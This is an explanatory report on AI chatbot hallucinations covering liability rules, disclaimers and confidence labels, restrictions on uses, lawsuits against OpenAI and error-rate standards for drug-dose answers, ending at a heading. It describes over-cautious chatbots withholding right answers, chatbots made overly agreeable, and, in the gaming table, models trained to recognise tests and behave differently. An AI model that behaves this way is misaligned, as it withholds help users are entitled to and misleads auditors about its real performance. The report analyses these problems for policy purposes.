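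The liability rule can affect whether a service stays open, as well as fairness. Suppose the service earns $3 million a year before these costs. Under fault-based liability it makes a profit of $2 million, and under strict liability it loses $2 million, so the developer would have to raise prices or close it. Closing it would be right if it were worth less than the $5 million it costs everyone together. But many chatbots are free or cheap, and users may get far more from them than they pay. If that extra benefit exceeded $2 million, closing the service would do more harm than good. This is the strongest form of the Hangzhou court's worry about innovation.

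Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when courts do not know what developers could do to reduce harm. Suppose research costing $1 million would halve the remaining harm, from $4 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would save $2 million in damages, so it would have good reason to pay for the research. Under negligence, a developer that already met the legal standard of care would save nothing in damages and might fear that its discovery would raise the standard. The problem is worse if the standard is the market average, as in Hangzhou, because no developer has to improve before the others do. AI companies have other reasons to improve accuracy, including competition, but those reasons are weaker for errors that customers never notice.

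Both rules can also make a chatbot too cautious. A developer may have to pay for a wrong answer but almost never for withholding a right one. Strict liability strengthens this incentive, because even a careful developer pays for every harmful error. A detector like the one in the earlier illustration, which withheld 14 right answers for each wrong one it stopped, could then be profitable. TCI Law raises the same concern about the Munich ruling. Google could largely avoid liability by keeping anything negative about any company out of its Overviews, but users who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would get no help.

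### Who can best bear the cost?

The usual reply to the worry that liability would harm innovation is that the maker can bear the cost better than the victim. Unlike a person who loses a job because a chatbot invented a conviction, a company can, as Sharkey explained, spread its losses among all its customers.

Neither side has much evidence about how liability would affect the industry. The Hangzhou court assumed that strict liability would hinder innovation, and the published accounts mention no data. In Munich, Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, and the judges replied that the company had not substantiated this.

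Whether makers can spread the cost of harm across their users depends on the rate of serious harm, which nobody has measured. If each serious harm costs $1 million and a billion users share the bill, the earlier illustrative figure of 500 serious harms a day would come to about $183 per user a year. With 19 a day it would be about $7, which most people would hardly notice, and with 13,500 a day it would be about $4,900, which almost nobody would pay.

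Insurance could help spread the cost, particularly for smaller companies, but cover may become harder to find. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in policies that exclude AI risks. If such exclusions became common, strict liability could favour the largest companies, because Google can pay for its own mistakes without insurance, while a small clinic with a chatbot may not be able to.

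The argument for making the company pay is strongest when the victim never used the chatbot. Users benefit from the chatbot and may have seen a warning, but the Munich publisher got no benefit from the Overview and had no chance to avoid it. Yet American law also restricts strict liability most in these cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not hold a publisher or broadcaster liable for defamation without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person. This rule may also protect a chatbot's developer, but that depends partly on whether the chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have not settled.

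The European Union has moved towards strict liability for physical harm. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation, so it would not have helped the publisher. It may not cover every dangerous answer either, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot made the same mistake, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the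 software or only in the information.

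## Do warning labels and disclaimers protect users?

Labels protect users a little, and how much depends on the kind of label. Many chatbots display a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", beside right and wrong answers alike, and experiments have found that it has weak and mixed effects. When a chatbot expresses doubt about a particular answer, people accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject some right ones. The law mostly requires a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, which doesn't indicate whether an answer is true.

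### Four kinds of label

| Label | Example | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | "You are chatting with an AI" | Chatbot providers in the EU and China, and some businesses in several American states |
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | No general duty in the EU or the US, but a Chinese court expects it |
| Expressed doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1962" | No general duty, though US federal agencies must buy models that acknowledge uncertainty |
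| Published error rate | "Wrong on 6% of questions about drug doses" | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU, once those rules apply |

The AI notice comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, chatbot providers must clearly tell people that they are dealing with an AI, whatever the system's risk class. The act makes an exception where it is obvious that the system is an AI. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* lists four duties in the article, which cover interactive systems, synthetic content, deepfakes, and software that recognises emotions or categorises people using biometric data.

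In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems. It deferred only certain parts of Article 50, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) points out, although some businesses took it for a general extension. The main deferred part is the duty to mark text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market before August, so that duty now covers old and new systems. Software must be able to read the mark, but a user may never see it.

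China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, including chatbot text, and hidden labels in file metadata. The Hangzhou court added a duty to warn users of errors, treating prominent notices as part of a developer's reasonable care.

American state laws are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned businesses from passing off a bot as a person in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a customer clearly asks. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires that users in a long conversation be reminded at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California also requires clinics that use AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless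 a licensed professional has reviewed the message. That exception is sensible because it gives clinics a reason to have a professional check messages.

A required label disclosing that a text is AI-made doesn't show whether the text is true. A correct drug dose and an invented one get the same label if a chatbot wrote both. The label also doesn't seem to make people much more critical. In a 2025 Stanford experiment, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly all of those who were told who the author was believed it, but the arguments changed people's opinions about as much whether or not they were told. The label does have other uses. For example, a customer who mistakes an airline's chatbot for an employee may be less inclined to check a promised refund against the airline's terms.

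### "AI can make mistakes"

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. General warnings were among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its advice.

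*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most favourable result. In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, people who had first disagreed with wrong advice switched to it 44% of the time with the reminder and 56% without. People who had first disagreed with right advice switched to it 71% of the time with the reminder and 66% without, a difference that could be due to chance. On the jars, the reminder did not clearly improve people's choices about when to follow the advice.

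This is modest evidence. The reminder did not make participants' final answers significantly more accurate, and the improvement on the logic questions only just passed the usual statistical threshold in a study with many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also asked people not to consult outside sources, so the experiment didn't test whether the reminder leads people to check answers elsewhere. If the reminder worked, it did so by making people think harder. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show how people respond after seeing hundreds.

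Longer warnings lower trust more, but it isn't clear that they improve decisions. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 Americans the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual one-line warning at the bottom of the screen. The others first read cards describing risks, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without).

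Every group in that experiment got some kind of warning, so it doesn't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect. It also measured attitudes, not whether people accepted false answers. Lower trust is not a benefit in itself. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trusting a chatbot helped people reach the right answer when its first reply was right and hurt them when that reply was wrong. A warning that lowers trust in every answer equally will therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

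### The missing medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to put some warnings in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for warnings such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025, and asked models to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

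| Year of the models' release | Medical questions with a disclaimer | Medical images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | lower for OpenAI's models, up to 57% for one of Google's |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The decline for questions is clear, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last figure for images looks wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers with 27% of mammograms, 69% of X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four models from 2025 is about 10%, so disclaimers on images fell by half but did not disappear.

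Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer. But their results show that the earlier disclaimers were badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong figure can be fatal. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. An answer that replaced "I am an AI" with "go to an emergency department if the pain spreads to your arm" would therefore count as a loss, though it is probably more useful to the patient.

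These models are now several generations old, so the figures may not describe chatbots in December 2026. The study also used the interface for software developers, which leaves out anything the app displays around the answer. Zhou and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Gemini still show a general disclaimer there. Some of the warning has therefore moved from the answer to the edge of the screen, where it is the same whether the user asks about chest pain or a film.

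### "I'm not sure, but"

Expressing doubt about a particular answer can give readers information that a disclaimer shown on every answer can't, provided the doubt appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. The best test of its effect on readers is an experiment from September 2023, in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Some had no AI. The rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw an impersonal version, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers added these phrases at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

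| What participants saw | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same questions) | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answer without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answer with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| "It's unclear" group, answer without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| "It's unclear" group, answer with doubt | 83% | 48% |

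Within the first group, "I'm not sure" raised participants' accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, expressing doubt this way helps overall when the answer has more than about a one in four chance of being wrong. The impersonal wording raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right, so its threshold is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why it matters which answers carry the doubt. Random doubt helped in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. It would do more harm than good in a chatbot that is wrong 13% of the time, as Claude Fable 5.2 is on the AA-Omniscience questions it answers. Such a chatbot would have to express doubt mainly where an error is likely, and its internal signals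 only partly identify those answers.

Expressions of doubt didn't fully protect people either. Participants who saw a wrong answer that began "I'm not sure" were right 52% of the time, still worse than those who had no AI. They also rated their intention to rely on the system lower, at 2.9 out of 5 instead of 3.25. A company may therefore lose users if its chatbot expresses honest doubt, as it may if the chatbot declines to answer.

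Small differences in wording have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer instead of looking it up when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". People were much more willing to reject an answer that expressed doubt here than in the medical experiment, probably because they had a simple choice between the chatbot's answer and looking it up. A developer can't assume that a phrase tested in one product will have the same effect in another.

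### What readers think "85% confident" means

Readers may not interpret a percentage as the developer intends, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI regularly. Some took a confidence score to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

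Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person judged a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or a combination of these. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked low confidence 3.62. So even with a low-confidence label, people on average rated the answer as more accurate than inaccurate.

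They were hardly better at judging the answers themselves, rating right ones 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. One wrong answer gave a maximum daily dose of 7,400 milligrams instead of 2,400. Here too, the researchers assigned the confidence labels without regard to whether the answer was right. The result shows how weakly people respond to such labels, but a well-calibrated label might still be worth having.

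Part of the problem is the text around the label. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong, perhaps because the answer feels complete. In another study they cite, rewriting explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how often the model was right. That seems a better remedy than attaching a low confidence score, such as 30%, to a paragraph that sounds certain.

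### For and against warnings

Labels cost little to add, and they let users decide whether to rely on an answer. Someone who wants a lead to follow up can still see a doubtful answer, which a chatbot that abstained would withhold. Labels may also help most the people who know least about language models. Zhou and colleagues found that, among people who saw only the usual disclaimer, those who understood the models least trusted them most. The risk cards narrowed this gap.

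A common objection to warnings is that people stop noticing the ones they see every day. This is plausible, and Bo and colleagues expect it of their own reminder, but nobody in these experiments saw a warning for long enough to test it. A standing disclaimer is the same on every answer, so even an attentive reader can't use it to decide which answers to check, and few people will check them all. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

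A more troubling problem is that a warning leaves checking to the user, who may be the person least able to do it, such as a patient told to verify a dose. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what or how. Trying to check may not help much. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) followed 22 people through four search tasks each and found almost no correlation (0.03) between using a checking tactic and getting the right answer. That study is small, and people may check most on the questions they find hardest, which would hide some of the benefit.

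A label that says how to check an answer shifts less of the burden onto the user than a general warning does. "Ask a pharmacist before you change your dose" gives the patient a specific step to take, unlike "AI can make mistakes." Blanchard and colleagues likewise found warnings about where a system tends to fail more promising than general ones.

Companies have a reason to display a general warning even if it doesn't change what users do, because warnings helped developers in court in Hangzhou and Georgia, though not in Munich. A court could remove that reason by giving a warning weight only if the company can show that it changes users' behavior. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford to test this, given that Bo and colleagues paid their 400 participants about $540 in total.

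### Publishing error rates by subject

A regulator could instead require each company to publish how often its chatbot is wrong, and how often it abstains, in subjects such as drug doses, tenancy law and benefits. None of the studies above tested how such figures affect users. The closest evidence is a study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, in which people caught more errors on three kinds of task after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Publishing both rates would also weaken the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues, because a company could no longer advertise accuracy alone.

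Companies would choose flattering questions if they tested their own chatbots, even though they know the products best. Full Fact argues that they "should not be marking their own homework", and reports that the head of Microsoft AI sees broad agreement on independent auditors with access to the systems. Independent testing is laborious, and the charity's first report covered only 22 questions. A government agency would have more money, but few people would want it to mark answers about its own government. It would be better for professional bodies to write the questions, such as pharmacists on doses and housing lawyers on tenancies, and for an independent laboratory to run the test.

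Scoring a model on each subject takes many more questions than giving it one overall score. The October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 71 per topic if they are evenly spread. If a model gets 12% of 71 questions wrong, the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points either way, too wide to rank most of the leading models. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 questions on that topic, and about 42,000 for the whole test. A regulator would do better to start with a few subjects in which errors are dangerous.

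A company could also improve its published figures without improving its chatbot.

| What the company could do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|
| Train the model on the test questions | Keep the questions secret and replace them often |
| Have the model abstain whenever a question is hard | Publish error and abstention rates side by side |
| Submit a more cautious setting than most users get | Test the default product through ordinary accounts |
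| Train the model to recognise the test and behave differently | Word the questions as real users do and hide who is asking |
| Replace the model after the test | Tie each figure to a version and test again after changes |

These worries are realistic. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times as high at one reasoning setting as at another, so a company could publish the rate for one setting and sell the model at the other. Similarly, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A tester could make this kind of cheating harder by secretly asking questions from ordinary accounts, but would then have to do without the special access that auditors usually want.

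Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the centre of regulation. They argue that a good score can encourage people to check less and can hide answers that are accurate but one-sided, flattering or manipulative. They would put more weight on expressing uncertainty and on a diversity of sources. Their objection is strong against a single number in an advertisement, but weaker against a table showing that a chatbot is good at tax and poor at drug interactions, since that gives people a reason to distrust it on particular subjects. Most users would probably never read the table, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would, and so would a court deciding whether the developer knew that its answers about medicines were unreliable.

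## Which uses have been restricted or banned, and should more be?

Courts punish lawyers who cite invented cases, several American states restrict chatbots that act as therapists, and New York will soon ban certain behavior by companion chatbots toward children. Italy came closer to a general ban than any other Western government when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, mainly over privacy. Most existing restrictions would apply even to a chatbot that was never wrong. The evidence supports further limits on uses such as drug dosing, where a false answer can injure someone who can't check it, but not a general ban.

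### Duties on professionals

The narrowest restriction applies to the professional who uses the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports its arguments. The rule is much older than chatbots, and it covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

Some judges have added duties specific to AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court for the same region proposed a similar certificate but dropped the idea in 2024. That was probably right, since judges can already punish lawyers under Rule 11 for skipping the check, and a careless lawyer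 could sign the certificate without doing the check.

According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, courts fined a California lawyer $10,000 and a New York lawyer $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. A Florida lawyer had to pay $1,000 and stop working on the case. English judges warned in 2025 that lawyers who file false citations could face contempt of court proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

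These duties target false statements, since no court fines a lawyer for citing a real and relevant case that a chatbot found. They also fall on the person who can most easily check the chatbot's answer. But they don't protect a patient at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain, because no professional checks the answer before the patient acts on it.

### Limits on therapy and licensed advice

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions or produce a treatment plan that no professional has reviewed. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so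 it is unclear how far it applies to a general chatbot whose user starts talking about depression.

Other states have set milder restrictions. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or from offering one specifically programmed to do so, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and limits advertising and the sale of users' data. California bars AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional.

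New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, is much broader. It would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. The bill covers medicine, law, psychology, engineering and other professions. Anyone harmed could sue for damages, and the operator could not avoid liability by notifying users that the chatbot is not human.

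There is a good argument for this bill. A person who gave strangers individual medical advice without a licence could go to prison, and it is odd that a company can do the same thing millions of times a day without one. But licensing laws have never covered everything a professional might say. In 1967 New York's highest court let a non-lawyer go on selling a book on how to avoid probate, because the book advised the general public rather than a particular client. A chatbot can explain what a tenancy deposit is, as a book does, but it can also tell one tenant what to write to one landlord, as a lawyer would. The bill would push companies to block that individual advice even when it was right and the tenant could not afford a lawyer.

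Some people are asking courts to apply existing licensing laws to chatbots. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, the pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, accuses OpenAI of negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine". Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that hours before the emergency, ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a separate claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. If such claims succeed, New York's bill would be largely unnecessary.

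### Companion chatbots and children

In October 2026 New York enacted a law that bars companies from offering 12 categories of chatbot feature to anyone under 18 from 1 January 2027, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state's attorney general can sue violators, and the penalties can include a more drastic remedy, shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These rules would prohibit a chatbot from pretending to be a lonely teenager, even if every fact it gave was right, but not from inventing a historical date for a homework essay.

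### Health chatbots as medical devices

Regulators in the United States and Europe already require evidence before a company sells software to diagnose or treat disease. The rules apply based on the product's intended purpose, which regulators infer largely from how the company describes and advertises it. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A company can therefore avoid these rules by disclaiming a medical purpose, even if millions of people use its chatbot for that purpose.

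American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, if the doctors can review the reasons for its recommendations. It does not exempt software that advises patients, who are less able to judge those reasons. This distinction is sensible, but it has little effect on a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose for it. By November 2025, when the Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to discuss chatbots for mental health, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI.

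Regulators could close this gap by looking at how people actually use a chatbot, which its maker can measure. They would then have to decide when giving ordinary health information counts as a medical purpose. A rule that treated every question about a headache as a diagnosis would cover almost every chatbot.

| Rule or proposal | Would it restrict a chatbot that was never wrong? |
|---|---|
| Court sanctions for invented cases | No |
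| Illinois' ban on AI therapy | Yes |
| California's ban on implying a health licence | Yes, because the deception concerns who is giving the advice |
| New York's bill on licensed advice | Yes, though correct advice would seldom cause harm to sue over |
| New York's law on companion chatbots for children | Yes |
| Medical device rules | Yes, if the maker claims a medical purpose, though it should pass review easily |

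Fixing hallucination would therefore remove the reason for only some of these rules. People may reasonably object to a child's attachment to a chatbot, or to therapy without a therapist, however accurate the chatbot is.

### What the lawsuits against makers are about

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. One section of its complaint, only six of 309 numbered paragraphs, claims that ChatGPT is unreliable. Florida cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and posts that promote it for managing one's health. It alleges that these did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

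Reliability appears in three of the ten counts, all under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The product-defect counts concern addiction, cognitive decline, and suggestions of self-harm or violence. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages, and an order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting the risks, but it does not ask for a particular level of accuracy. OpenAI could probably comply with the part about reliability by changing its advertisements, without making ChatGPT more accurate.

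A few of Florida's facts are questionable. The state presents the broadcasters' 45% figure for news answers as an error rate, although the figure also includes answers with poor sourcing. Its most serious example of a false answer comes from a lawsuit by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. If true, this shows how a false statement can kill, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

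On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The states mainly argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust. This overlaps with hallucination when a chatbot confirms a false belief to please the user, but an agreeable chatbot can also do harm without saying anything false.

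The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models, which has nothing to do with false answers. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections and says that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is true, but it doesn't answer a charge of deception, because a company can describe an imperfect product honestly.

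The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has looked at both kinds of harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they protect children, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In July 2023 it had demanded information from OpenAI about false and disparaging statements about real people.

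| Action | Inaccurate answers or claims of reliability | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Part of three counts out of ten | Self-harm, violence, addiction, children's data |
| Eight states' suits, October 2026 | Dangerous medical advice | Agreeable design, self-harm, child safety |
| California's suit, November 2026 | Not the subject | Cybersecurity incidents |
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Not the subject | Child safety |
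| FTC demand to OpenAI, July 2023 | False statements about people | Data security |

The California suit is the one announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Two smaller cases deal more directly with accuracy. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state had concluded the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence.

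These cases required neither a new law nor a decision on whether hallucination can be fixed. The privacy group EPIC draws a similar lesson from the Florida suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), writing that "No law has an AI exemption." But consumer protection law works best against specific claims a company makes about its product, and is much weaker when a company makes no promises about the chatbot it sells but people trust it anyway.

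### The case for withdrawing chatbots

Few critics have argued in print that chatbots should be permanently banned for giving false answers. More often, critics want companies to withdraw chatbots until some condition is met. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, asked the FTC to halt new commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent assessment before any later release. Kampmark (2026), in *Defective products*, discusses the states' allegations of deception and argues that companies should have introduced AI more cautiously. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold the makers responsible but does not call for withdrawal.

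Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that regulators should recall systems that break basic rules, such as by defaming real people. He would not excuse developers who argued that this is too hard to prevent because language models have no notion of truth. On this view, a company that cannot make its product comply with the law should not sell it.

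One argument for withdrawing chatbots is that companies have not shown them to be safe for each use, and general warnings do little to protect people. Limits on particular uses work only if software can recognise those uses, but withdrawal does not depend on this. Withdrawal also protects people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom a chatbot falsely accused of crimes.

### What a ban would cost and miss

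The most obvious reply is that people would lose many correct answers, and those with no doctor, lawyer or tutor to ask would lose the most. Russell's rule would avoid some of this loss because it applies only to certain kinds of statement, but a strict reading would still require removing a whole chatbot for one defamatory answer. When newspapers defame people, courts make them pay damages or print corrections rather than close.

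In the United States, a ban would also face a serious free-speech challenge. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill that would only have required chatbots to warn users of possible inaccuracy. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two lawmakers introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues, and that the legislature passed it almost unanimously. Hochul objected that it covered artistic and expressive content and might violate the Constitution. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on similar grounds.

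The veto does not show that courts would have struck the bill down, and a narrower bill about factual answers would have avoided Hochul's main objection. Still, a ban restricts far more speech than a warning does and limits what users can read, so it would need a much stronger justification.

Open-weight models are a practical obstacle to a ban, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone with a suitable computer can download and run a copy. A government can order OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but nobody can recall millions of copies of a model from private machines. People who moved to those copies might also lose the search tools and safeguards that a large company provides. Still, most people use whichever chatbot is easiest to reach and would not install their own, so a ban would greatly reduce use without ending it.

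Others would turn to different sources, such as a forum, a video or a friend, and some of those are worse. Italy's block provides a little evidence of how people respond to a ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for evading online censorship more during the block. They also found that Italian programmers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, which suggests that people adapt quickly. But nobody has measured whether the block left Italians better or worse informed.

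Withdrawing chatbots "until errors fall below a set level" is also difficult because a chatbot has no single error rate. A 5% limit, for example, would allow the leading models if they were tested on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, but would ban some of them if they were tested on the expert questions of AA-Omniscience. A limit therefore makes sense only for a particular use.

### A performance standard for drug doses

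Under a performance standard, a chatbot could answer a certain kind of question only if tests showed that its error rate was low enough. A chatbot that failed would have to refer users with those questions to another source, such as a pharmacist or the official leaflet, but could still answer other questions.

Drug dosing is a good candidate for a limit on chatbot errors, since the right answers are on record and mistakes can be fatal. In a 2012 study for Britain's General Medical Council, Tony Avery and colleagues found prescribing or monitoring errors in about 5% of the items that English family doctors prescribed, and severe errors in about one in 550. Limiting a chatbot's wrong answers to 5% of all questions asked would therefore hold it to roughly the standard of ordinary practice. That is arguably too generous, because a pharmacist may catch a doctor's mistake, while nobody checks the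 chatbot's. A limit of 1% would allow for the missing check.

No public test measures the latest models on doses alone, so the table uses their AA-Omniscience results as a stand-in. Coverage is the share of questions a model answered in full, correctly or not.

| Model and setting | Coverage | Wrong-answer share | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 91% | about 12% | Fails | Fails |
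| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 82% | about 17% | Fails | Fails |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 62–63% | 4–5% | Passes narrowly | Fails |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 50% | about 2% | Passes | Fails |

All four models would probably do better on questions about common doses, especially if they were given the official leaflets. The table mainly shows how the standard would work. The 5% limit would exclude the model with the most correct answers and admit one that fully answers only half the questions.

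Fable might pass the standard if Anthropic added a check. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones. With the same reductions, Fable would be wrong on about 4% of questions and have 72% coverage, better than Carbon on both counts. But the check removed only a third of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. With that reduction, Fable would still be wrong on 8% of questions and would fail. A standard would give Anthropic a strong reason to test how well the check works on Fable.

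A single limit also counts all errors equally, although a dose 5% too high is usually harmless and one ten times too high may kill. The standard should therefore have a separate limit for severe errors, perhaps the family doctors' rate of one in 550. If a chatbot answered 1,650 representative questions without a severe error, a regulator could be about 95% confident that it met that limit. Pharmacists could write that many questions, but they would need new ones for each new model.

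### Gaming the standard, and real users

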